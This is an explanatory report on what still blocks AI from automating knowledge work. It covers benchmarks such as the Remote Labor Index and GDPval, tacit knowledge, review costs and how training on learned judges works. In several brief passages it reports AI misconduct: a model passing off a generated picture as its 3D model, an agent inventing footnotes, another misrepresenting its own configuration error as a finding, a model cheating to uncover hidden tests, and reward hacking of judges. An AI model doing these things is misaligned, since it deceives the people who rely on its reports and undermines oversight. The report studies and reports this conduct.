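# What still stands in the way of automating knowledge work with AI

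## What would it mean to automate knowledge work, and what is a bottleneck?

Knowledge work is paid work that produces information, judgement or design, and that people can mostly do at a computer. Accountants, lawyers, programmers, market analysts and editors all do it. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, put the value of such work at more than $40 trillion worldwide in 2025. Scherer (2026), a critic of the company, quotes the figure in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*. It comes from a filing in which Anthropic described its market to investors, so the company had an interest in a high estimate.

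AI systems can already do many pieces of this work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by roughly a hundred experts, found that leading systems pass licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software from simple prompts. It also found that AI agents could not yet handle the range of complex tasks and the long-term planning needed to fully automate many jobs. Its evidence stops in late 2025 and models have improved a good deal since, but people still handle most knowledge work.

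### Tasks, jobs and accepted results

According to *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a job usually combines several tasks, and an occupation combines jobs with different mixes of tasks. These levels are easy to confuse. In 2013 the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put a 94 percent probability on the automation of accountants and auditors. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, the economist Luis Garicano compares that number with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures from a decade later, which show 1.6 million accountants and auditors and projected growth of 5 percent through 2034. The bureau projected a 6 percent fall for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks.

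Garicano's explanation turns on what it costs to separate one task from the rest. Clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, which a firm can split off and hand to software. An accountant also interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit that a bank will rely on and carries the legal exposure. He calls the clerk's tasks a weak bundle and the accountant's a strong one. (Employment projections are forecasts too, and these may age as badly as the 94 percent.)

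Even within a single task, help from AI differs from replacement by it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) sorts the steps of a workflow into manual, augmented and automated. In a manual step, a person uses no AI. In an augmented step, a person uses AI and verifies its output. AI completes an automated step with no direct human intervention, but in the paper's model such a step is always part of a longer run of AI work, and a person checks the final output. Full automation of a task is stricter, because AI must take the task from request to accepted result with no human step in between.

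*Messy Jobs*, by Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, brings cost into the definition with an "autonomy threshold". Zhang (2026) gives the fullest account of it in *什么样的工作，AI抢不走？* ("What work can AI not take away?"). AI crosses the threshold when it can deliver a finished product that meets the user's needs, at a lower cost than keeping a person on to review the work, correct it or answer for it. Until then AI makes the worker more productive, but once across the threshold it competes with the worker. In Garicano's examples, which Coy reports in *May Your Job Be Messy*, AI is already crossing the threshold for a function in a well-specified program or a routine contract clause, while the jobs of nurses and store managers remain mostly below it. Because the threshold depends on cost, high accuracy alone may not be enough. A system that gets 99 cases in 100 right can still fall short if someone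 has to read all hundred to find the bad one.

There is also a gap between core capability and the finished result that clients pay for. Core capability is the ability to do the central part of a task when someone has stated it clearly and supplied the material. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI systems can produce finished results. It uses 240 real projects, most of them from freelancers, each with its brief, input files and the professional's finished work. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept an AI system's version as the commissioned work. The team first tried detailed scoring checklists but found them inadequate, because work, particularly in design, could satisfy the checklist and still fail professional standards.

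That standard is strict, but the index covers less than a whole commission. The freelancers supplied briefs with enough information to finish the project, and Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required human interaction. The test therefore begins after someone has worked out what the client wants.

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a smaller trial in which its author asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article on a survey of AI forecasts. The author gave the model the survey questions, the results and earlier articles as a guide to style. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in total, the final draft was readable but had so many small errors that the author preferred to start again from scratch. This is one writer's verdict on a model that newer ones have overtaken, but it shows that a draft can look nearly done and still save its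 recipient no work.

### One commission from request to sign-off

Suppose a manufacturer of commercial ovens asks a small consultancy for a report on the Polish market by the end of the month. The consultancy would like to give the whole job to an AI system.

Someone first has to work out what the client wants. "The Polish market" might mean restaurants, or it might mean supermarkets that bake bread in the shop. The board may be deciding whether to enter Poland, or it may have already decided and want figures to show its bank. The request is ambiguous, meaning that it leaves open something the worker must settle to do the job well. An experienced consultant would call the client and ask. She would also know things that nobody at either firm has written down, such as that the client's finance director dismisses any forecast longer than three years.

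Her know-how is tacit knowledge, and asking her to write it all down would achieve little. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* argues that an experienced programmer would have to write millions of words and would still leave out things they had never consciously thought about, which come to mind only when a particular task calls for them. Some of the reasons behind a piece of software exist only in the memories of people who were at a meeting. Ambiguity and tacit knowledge are the same kind of obstacle, since in both cases the worker needs information missing from the request and the files.

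The next step is to gather the files. The client's sales figures sit in a system that only its employees may log into, and the consultancy's licence for a trade database forbids automated access. These are deployment barriers, meaning obstacles outside the model such as access rights, old software, liability or staff incentives. A more capable model would still need permission to use either source. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* gives a real example from American medicine, where replacing the scheduler in a doctor's office with AI would not necessarily speed up the privacy permissions for handling patients' records. Tacit knowledge matters again here, because the shared folder holds three versions of the distributor list and everyone in the office knows which one is wrong.

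Once the question is settled and the data is in hand, the analysis relies almost entirely on core capability: estimating the number of bakeries, projecting replacement rates and comparing prices. Suppose it yields forty findings, and the report has room for perhaps five. The market's growth of 4 percent a year may matter less than the fact that one competitor has signed up most of the country's repair engineers. Choosing the findings well takes taste, the ability to judge which of several workable options is better when no rule or test settles it. Much of the writing also takes taste, including deciding how early to present bad news.

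Then somebody has to check the draft. A verifiable task is one whose result people can check quickly and objectively, such as code that comes with tests. Parts of the market report are verifiable, since a reviewer can trace a price to its source, but nobody can check the forecast against what happens in the Polish market until after the client has spent the money. So the reviewer has to reconstruct the reasoning behind the forecast, which may take about as long as doing it afresh, and faster drafting only leaves more drafts waiting for review. The piece in The Argument describes the same problem in journalism, where finishing three extra articles a week would require editors to work three times as fast.

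Finally, a partner at the consultancy approves the report, and the firm is responsible if it turns out to be wrong. Taking responsibility is separate from checking. A partner might read the report in an hour and find nothing to correct, and the client would still want a partner's name on it. Silicon Continent asks who is legally responsible if AI drafts, a human signs and the product goes wrong. An AI agent cannot be sued. For the oven maker, that makes responsibility a deployment barrier, even if the system makes no mistakes.

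In practice, the four obstacles (taste, ambiguity and unwritten knowledge, checking, and deployment barriers) are hard to tell apart from the outside. If the report leads with the wrong finding, the system may lack taste, or nobody may have told it about the finance director. Better training might help with the first problem, while a ten-minute phone call would have uncovered the information missing in the second.

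### When a step limits the whole

An obstacle is a bottleneck when it limits the whole job no matter how fast or good the other steps become. In the simplest case, it limits how quickly the job can be done. Suppose the market report takes 40 hours, 8 of which are spent on client calls, review and approval. Even if AI cut the other 32 hours to zero, the job would still take 8 hours, so improving the analysis could make it at most five times faster.

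Quality can work in a similar way. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, model production as many tasks whose qualities multiply:

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here each q is the quality of one task, with 1 meaning perfect. Six tasks at 0.95 give an overall quality of about 0.74. If five tasks are perfect and the sixth, settling what the client wants, reaches only 0.5, the overall quality is 0.5, and spending more on analysis doesn't raise it. Multiplication is a harsh modelling choice, since in real offices somebody often catches a bad brief halfway through. But it shows why a system can improve at most of a job without the client noticing. Under the same assumption, workers can also benefit. In Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a lawyer whom AI has freed from document review can give more care to strategy, so the remaining human task may be done better and become more valuable.

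The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues point out that one human check at the end of a run of AI steps takes the same effort however long the run is. The consultancy could have AI find the data, analyse it and write the draft, and review only the draft. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the run succeeds about 73 percent of the time. Giving the middle step to a person might raise that figure, but it would also break the run and add another point at which someone must check or take over. So it may make sense for a firm to give AI a step that its staff do better. Demirer and colleagues also found that the steps people use AI for are next to one another far more often than chance would produce. The best data on AI use do not record the order of tasks within occupations, so for part of this result they had to use a language model to supply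 it.

Bottlenecks also move as tasks are automated. Epoch AI staff, for example, draft questions before podcast interviews. If a model could write better questions than they do, the bottleneck would become the live conversation, where someone has to understand an answer and think of a good follow-up. People often discover the next bottleneck only when they reach it, so forecasts of the form "this job is just X, and AI will soon do X" tend to be too early.

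### How models learn, and what surrounds them

A language model is a large network of numerical connections, called weights, that training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm changes the weights slightly when a prediction is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it leaves the model with broad knowledge but little direction.

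Developers then refine the model, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores for some tasks come from human preferences, but in mathematics and programming they can come from a computer checking whether an answer matches the correct one or code passes its tests. The computer can repeat these checks as often as training requires. No equivalent check exists for whether a market report chose the right five findings. This training has also taught models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which uses more computing power on each request and helps most with problems that break into steps.

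An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps. It makes a plan, uses a tool such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, reads the result and decides what to do next. It does this through a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. For the Polish report, a scaffold might supply a login to the sales system, a file of notes on the client and an instruction to rerun any calculation whose totals don't match. Without a scaffold, the same model could work only from what somebody pasted into a chat window.

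Further training changes a model's weights, but improving its scaffold does not. An agent on the job can save a note about the finance director in its scaffold's memory, but the model itself ordinarily stays the same until its developer trains it again. Lasting improvement from experience after release is called continual learning.

### Two claims about what comes next

Some people claim that progress now comes mainly from making better use of the ability models already have. They call the gap between what existing models can do and what people actually get from them a "capability overhang", and they call removing the limits that keep a model from using its ability "unhobbling". If they are right, the oven maker's report fails mostly because the model lacks a login, a fuller brief or a note in a file, and a more capable model would fail without them too. The alternative is that the larger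 gains still come from making models more capable. The line between using ability better and adding to it is open to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to refinement after pre-training and to extra computing power at the time of use, and one can count that refinement either as drawing out existing ability or as adding new ability.

The other claim is that the remaining bottlenecks are temporary. The author at Epoch AI expects the limits on the job to keep shifting for years, but writes that "The last bottlenecks will eventually fall." The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. This is compatible with the Epoch AI view, since it concerns how abruptly the change happens rather than where it ends. Garicano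 grants in Silicon Continent that AI could in principle acquire the standing to make binding decisions and answer for them, but notes that the courts, registries and licensing bodies that give human managers that standing took centuries to build. Without a date, the claim is of little use to the consultancy, or to anyone choosing a career, because a temporary bottleneck could last three years or thirty.

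## How much professional work can AI agents complete on their own today?

In July 2026, the best AI system tested on the Remote Labor Index completed about one freelance project in six well enough for a client to accept. On GDPval, an OpenAI test that also draws on real professional work, AI models had caught up with human experts months earlier. Both studies were careful, and their results differ because they tested different work against different standards.

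### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped categories where the work is physical, needs a team or a conversation with the client, or has results that can't be judged right away, as with search engine optimisation. They then advertised for freelancers in the remaining categories and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The 358 freelancers had an average of 89 earlier jobs on the platform. After adding a few dozen projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, the team had 240 projects in 23 categories.

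Many of the projects involve video and animation, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio or architecture. Half of the projects took the professional 11.5 hours or less, and half cost $200 or less, but a few very large ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633. The professionals reported these times and prices themselves.

Some of the exclusions make the index easier for AI and others make it harder. The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, which is probably among the work AI does worst. But Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing, partly because AI could already do many of those projects and including them would have revealed little. The index's main score, the automation rate, is the share of its projects in which judges find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. It doesn't estimate the share of all remote work that AI can do.

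Three people judge each project as a reasonable client would, and the majority decides. The judges know which version is the AI's. If the professional's work has small flaws, they allow the AI similar ones, but they may stop and fail a project as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. A judgement took 11 minutes on average.

In the original study, the judges agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time. That is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly every project failed, and two people who rejected almost every project without looking at them would agree about as often. The researchers' own checks are more reassuring. They rechecked every project the judges had passed, and found no wrongly failed projects among 50 chosen at random. They expect agreement to drop as AI work improves and its faults become harder to spot.

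### One apartment, and why the AI's version failed

One client sent a scanned floor plan of an apartment, photographs of its bathroom and some extra measurements. The brief required three bathroom designs, each with several realistic images and a board showing the finishes, and six furniture layouts. The designer had to develop one of the layouts into detailed plans for lighting, flooring, electrical points and toilet installation. The client's plan was metric, but the furniture layouts had to be in feet and inches.

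OpenAI's GPT-5.5 returned a 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture that supposedly depicted it, but it had made the picture separately with an image generator. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, shows the two side by side. The model is misshapen and has no surface textures. A builder could not have worked from it, though the picture might have pleased a client at a glance.

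Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed 3D model, but the Center for AI Safety judged that they still fell short of finished work. Fable 5 also failed a project to remodel an engagement ring around a stone of a different cut. Its ring looked far better than those of earlier systems, but up close, the prongs that hold the stone were rounded and carelessly made.

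Failures in 2025 were often crude. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations. They found poor quality in 46 percent of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent, though a deliverable could have several faults. One agent supplied eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. In some architectural projects, the house looked different from one view to the next.

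### From 2.5 percent to about 16

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects. The ones it completed tended to be cheap, and were together worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2 percent.

Scale Labs' public *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard listed the following rates in late July 2026. The project counts in the last column are calculated from these rates.

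| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1 percent. The Decoder explains that the evaluators could assess only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. A rate of 16.1 percent matches 35 successes out of 218, while 15.8 percent matches 38 out of 240, so it looks as though the judges later finished the set and passed three more. This discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty due to chance. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, 38 successes would be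 compatible with a true rate between about 12 and 21 percent.

Better models explain only part of the rise, because the makers also gave the newer ones a better setup. In 2025 no agent spent more than $30 on a project, and the average was $2.34. By July 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 installed applications, a powerful graphics chip when it needed one and a second agent to criticise its drafts. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Opus 4.8 had the same tools as Fable 5 but got about half as many projects accepted, so the model evidently still matters a good deal.

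Those budgets are upper limits rather than typical costs, but they affect whether firms would give the work to agents. A freelancer would do half of these projects for $200 or less. An agent that spent close to $150 per attempt and succeeded once in six attempts would cost about $900 per usable result, plus the cost of checking which results were usable.

Fable 5's score is also becoming outdated, because the July leaderboard predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Agents have since improved at operating software through its windows and menus, one of the skills the index requires. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a test in which AI models play the strategy card game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. Playing a card game is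 very different from using architectural software, but it would be surprising if the best agents of December 2026 still completed only 16 percent.

### GDPval, where AI matches the experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from the American economy instead of a freelance market. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP and, within each, the occupations with the highest total earnings among those done mainly on a computer. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design drawing. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from 220 of them, five for each occupation. A task takes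 an expert seven hours on average.

Another expert in the same occupation graded the results by ranking the unlabelled deliverables, which took more than an hour per comparison. The blinding was imperfect because the models have recognisable habits, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Any two experts agreed on which piece of work was better only 71 percent of the time.

At launch, the graders rated 47.6 percent of the deliverables from the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the human expert's or better. Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, including document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Most models lost to the experts mainly because they did not fully follow the instructions. By February 2026, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably surpassed them.

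Yet GPT-5.2 completed only six of the 240 projects on the Remote Labor Index, and Opus 4.6 completed ten.

### Why the scores are so far apart

OpenAI's test and the Remote Labor Index both supply the context for each task, and both require a finished product without any rounds of revision from a client. The Remote Labor Index's original instructions also told agents not to ask any questions. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real life it often takes effort to work out what a task involves, and in a separate experiment on OpenAI's test they found that models did worse with less context. These shared features make both tests simpler than a real job, but they can't explain why one score is so much lower than the other.

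The kind of work explains more of the gap between the two tests' results. GDPval includes some audio, video and design files, but much of it consists of the documents, presentations and spreadsheets that office workers produce. The index has far more animation, 3D modelling and architecture. Even in 2025, the few index projects that agents completed included report writing and code for interactive charts, along with some image and audio work, so the two tests seem to agree fairly well where they overlap. Mazeika and colleagues accept that models are close to human parity on the kinds of task GDPval covers, but they see this as evidence that AI can assist workers, which is a weaker claim than that it can complete whole projects.

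Much of the work on the index also requires specialist software, whereas GDPval leaves out tasks that need proprietary tools. An agent designing an apartment has to build a 3D model, look at it from several angles, notice that a wall is in the wrong place and move it. In the original study, many failures occurred because agents could not check their own work in this way, especially in architecture, games and web development. GPT-5 completed about two projects with a screen and mouse and about four with a text-only command line, though a difference this small could easily be luck. The available programs may also have limited the agents. The July setup relied on free ones such as Blender and FreeCAD, while some briefs ask for files in the formats of commercial software, so a human freelancer using the same computer might also have failed a few projects.

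The standard of success also differs, although both headline scores count AI work that is "as good as or better than" a professional's. GDPval's graders choose which piece of work they prefer, so a report with a wrong figure can still win if the expert's report has a weaker structure, and a usable report can lose. On the index, one serious defect fails a project, however good the rest is. Suppose a project calls for ten files and an agent gets each one right 83 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it will get all ten right, and so pass, only about 16 percent of the time.

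It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the type of work and how much from the grading standard, because neither team graded the same deliverables by both standards. The low scores for 3D and video work make it unlikely that the standard explains the whole gap. A misshapen bathroom would also lose a side-by-side comparison if the grader opened the 3D model.

### How much real work the tests cover

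Neither score measures the percentage of knowledge work that AI can do. GDPval uses wage data to select 44 of 831 occupations, and five graded tasks per occupation can't represent everything an accountant or a lawyer does in a year. The GDPval paper calls the benchmark a limited first cut. It leaves out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge or on communication between people, which are a large part of the job in some of the 44 occupations. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes project management, recruitment and customer service. Its tasks are self-contained projects, because that is what freelancers sell. Neither test resembles the work of an employee who looks after the same set of accounts for three years.

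Mazeika and colleagues argue that earlier tests lean too heavily on software, research and writing, where AI is already relatively strong. They sorted tasks into software, research and writing, and everything else, and found that "everything else" made up a much larger share of the freelance market than of GDPval or HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. But for the market, they classified the names of Upwork's categories rather than the jobs inside them, so a category with a handful of jobs counted as much as one with thousands. They note that actual jobs lean more towards software. The earlier tests are probably still too narrow, but by less than the comparison suggests.

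The overall score also depends on the mix of projects in the index. The same agent would score higher with more programming projects and lower with more animation. The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent is easier to interpret than the 15.8 percent itself because the mix stayed the same throughout.

### Longer projects are not harder for AI

The index also produced an awkward result for a popular way of measuring AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. The research organisation METR publishes the best-known estimates. Researchers usually calculate a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures:

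P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, a reflects how well the model does overall, and b describes how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve passes through 50 percent where log t = a/b. This point is meaningful only if b is clearly positive, which means that longer tasks are harder for the model.

On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with project length, which the Center for AI Safety measured by how long the projects had taken professionals. The time-horizon formula gives no sensible result when success doesn't fall as projects get longer. According to the Center, human time is a poor guide to what AI finds difficult. Current agents may fail at tasks that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing a piece of music or trying out a real-time video game, yet finish in minutes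 some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

A model's time horizon on one set of tasks can badly overstate how much other work it can complete. In February 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-5.2's horizon on METR's tasks at 6.6 hours. Project times on the index follow a log-normal distribution, and a rough calculation from their median and mean suggests that about a third of the projects took professionals less than 6.6 hours. If the horizon applied to these projects, GPT-5.2 should have completed more than half of them, or at least a sixth of the whole index, but it completed only one project in forty.

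Time horizons may still work well enough for one kind of task at a time. The Center accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI in some fields, such as programming. Epoch AI reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures. At 100 times shorter, a five-hour horizon becomes three minutes. But horizons for computer use were growing at about the same rate, doubling roughly twice a year. A forecast that uses the horizon for programming to conclude that AI will soon do any job made up of day-long tasks wrongly assumes that every kind of task has the same horizon.

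The flat line is also uncertain, because even Fable 5 had only 38 successes across all project lengths, and about one project in six has no recorded completion time. The result also pools very different kinds of work. Longer projects could be harder within each kind, such as animation or programming, and the overall line could still be flat if the long projects included more of the work that AI does well.

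### Whether tests favour tidy work

Epoch AI thinks nearly all such tests give too favourable a picture. People who build a test want to run it quickly and often, so they choose tasks with clear instructions and a definite end. Real work is messier, and good scores may not carry over to it. Epoch AI cites the example of GDPval, where models matched the experts soon after its release while AI's effects on the economy remained muted.

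People can also try AI on their own work and report what happens. In one such trial, a researcher tested AI on three tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a poor article on AI forecasts. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The page worked, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing. The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform, a job that normally takes the researcher about two hours. Claude copied the text one block at a time. ChatGPT Atlas transferred the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

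The researcher gave even odds that AI would manage the web page by late 2027, the transfer by mid-2028 and the article by around the end of 2028. These are one person's guesses, made after 30 to 60 minutes on each task with models that are now old.

A larger trial followed in October. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe giving six AI models 11 real tasks from the organisation, ranging from designing graphics to planning research, and judging the results by the standards it applies to staff. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would receive, and it got one attempt without help. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. According to Hong and colleagues, the organisation would still have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision if an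 employee had submitted it.

Some of the mistakes were serious. While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. In a more recent round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of those newer models met the standard for employees, nor did the other four tested.

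All this supports the view that agents can score well on tests and still produce work that nobody would accept. In the October trial, models also did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, which is consistent with Epoch AI's argument. But the agents failed badly at moving an article from one website to another, which is about as clearly defined as office work gets. The projects on the Remote Labor Index also have full briefs and definite deliverables, and Fable 5 failed five out of six of them. Messiness makes tasks harder, but an agent that can't use the software will also fail at tidy ones.

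The need for quick automatic marking doesn't explain GDPval's clean tasks very well either, because human experts spent more than an hour on each comparison. A simpler explanation is that a fair comparison requires everyone to work from the same instructions.

Epoch AI's own trials are biased in the other direction. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their set because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the organisation has partly automated that step. This is a sensible way to keep a test informative, and Mazeika and colleagues did something similar when they left out content writing. But if researchers remove tasks as AI masters them, AI will keep failing the remaining tasks even as the amount of work it can do grows. A better way to measure that growth would be to record how many of an organisation's tasks have been removed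 from the list and how many hours they used to take.

The muted economic effects are also weaker evidence against GDPval than they first appear. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because firms had to change their procedures and governments their rules. The same could be happening with AI. A model might match an accountant on the test's tasks and still make little difference to accountancy for several years, and we could not tell from economic statistics alone whether it was good at the work or only at tests.

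## Do AI systems lack taste, and can taste be trained?

When people complain that an AI system has no taste, they often mean that it has poor aesthetic judgement. It might write padded prose or design an engagement ring with clumsy prongs. In a consultancy, taste more often means choosing what is worth doing, such as which five of forty findings belong in a report on Poland, or whether the client should be asking about Poland at all. Taste can also mean sensing that a result is wrong before being able to say why, as when an analyst reads that Polish bakeries replace their ovens every two years and goes back to check the data.

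A designer with a good eye for aesthetics can still be bad at choosing projects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses Claude to develop its own models, describes research taste as picking important problems, knowing which findings to believe and recognising when to give up on a method. The description doesn't mention aesthetics. Anthropic thinks people still have better research taste than AI. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* similarly expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

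### Why training favours work with a test

Take a programming task that comes with tests. During reinforcement learning, the model writes, say, sixteen versions of a fix. A computer runs the tests and gives each version a score of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose four pass, so the average score is 0.25. In the simplest form of the method, each version then changes the model's weights in proportion to

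(score − average score) × ∇ log P(answer)

The last term is the direction the weights must move to make that answer more likely. The multiplier is 0.75 for the four versions that passed and −0.25 for the other twelve. Training therefore makes answers like the four more likely and answers like the twelve less likely, without anyone having to explain why an answer worked.

This only goes well if the scores are quick to produce and mostly right. If an experienced consultant needs an hour to judge a market report, a hundred thousand scores would take about fifty years of full-time work. Consultants would also disagree, as the experts on GDPval did in 29 percent of cases. Each mistaken score pushes the model the wrong way. Random mistakes average out over more attempts, but scoring those attempts takes more hours. Scoring reports by the client's eventual sales in Poland would be no better, because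 sales depend on much besides the report.

AI has improved fastest on tasks that a computer can score. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system, and the faster version must still pass every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, but every model started from the same one.

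Even a test only approximates what people want. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. The cheating included attempts to uncover hidden tests.

### When the judge is also a model

Developers who have no test can train a substitute. They show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model to predict those choices. This "reward model" can then score as many answers as the training needs. Alternatively, developers can write down criteria and have a language model grade answers against them.

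In both cases, the model gets credit for whatever raises its score, whether or not a person would agree. The judge's score can be written as

S = Q + E

where Q is the real quality of an answer and E is the judge's error. Training rewards S and can't separate the two parts. If quality and error vary independently and by similar amounts, following the same bell curve, about half of a top-scoring answer's apparent lead over the average will be error. The other half is real, which is why learned judges are useful. The danger is that the model will find a kind of answer that the judge badly overrates. If good market reports in the training data tended to sound confident, a model could raise its score by sounding confident about everything, including forecasts that deserve a warning.

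This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. An AI reviewer that judges research only from the written paper can have the same problem, because a paper can describe an experiment well even if nobody ran it. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, cites an earlier test in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80 percent of tasks.

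### How much judgement written criteria miss

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure what written criteria leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from seven fields: programming, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements are decisions that people made for their own reasons, such as a conference accepting a paper, a news site putting a story on its home page, or thousands of readers voting for a joke.

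From these decisions the researchers built 42 prediction tasks, and for each task they compared three kinds of predictor:

- The "verifiable" predictor saw only what a computer program could check, such as whether a code change broke any tests.
- The "articulated" predictor could also use a language model's marks for criteria stated in words, such as whether a proof skips any steps.
- The full predictor could use the text itself as well, and learned directly from past decisions.

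Spangher and colleagues use the term "articulability gap" for the full predictor's lead over the articulated one. The gap represents preferences that people share but the criteria don't capture.

They score each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen winning text above a randomly chosen losing one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of predictable preference that criteria can express is therefore

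(AUC of articulated predictor − 0.5) / (AUC of full predictor − 0.5)

For votes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the articulated predictor scored 0.665 and the full predictor scored 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the articulated predictor achieved 57 percent of the full predictor's gain (0.165/0.292), so the criteria missed 43 percent. Some of the full predictor's lead came from irrelevant clues, so Spangher and colleagues put the missing share for this task at between 34 and 43 percent.

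In programming, mathematics, journalism and law, written criteria captured at least 85 percent of the predictable preference. The figures for humour, fiction and academic peer review ranged from 61 to 85 percent. Jokes were easier than expected, with criteria such as misdirection capturing about 85 percent of what made readers vote for them. Surprisingly, automatic correctness checks barely predicted which answer a person on a mathematics forum would accept, while criteria about clear and complete argument did somewhat better. Perhaps most of the answers were correct, and people chose among them on other grounds.

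One explanation for the gap is that the criteria were poor. Spangher and colleagues used four automatic methods to look for more. They then estimated what was still missing, using a technique from ecology for counting unseen species. Neither this work nor a better AI judge closed the gap. But no specialist wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might be able to describe what an automatic search missed. The decisions are also only rough evidence of quality, since citations, for instance, measure attention.

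Two people who read the texts with the largest gaps noticed clear writing, a twist, or a new idea or style, but struggled to define these qualities further. The gap tended to be wider when more people took part in a decision. For fiction, it was large for crowd votes and absent from editors' best-of lists, so crowds seem to rely more on unstated taste than experts do.

The full predictor was itself a language model, and it learned from past decisions much of what the written criteria left out. It had 8 billion weights, which is small by the standards of 2026. The study suggests that AI can learn at least some taste, and that training on past decisions works better than training on written criteria alone.

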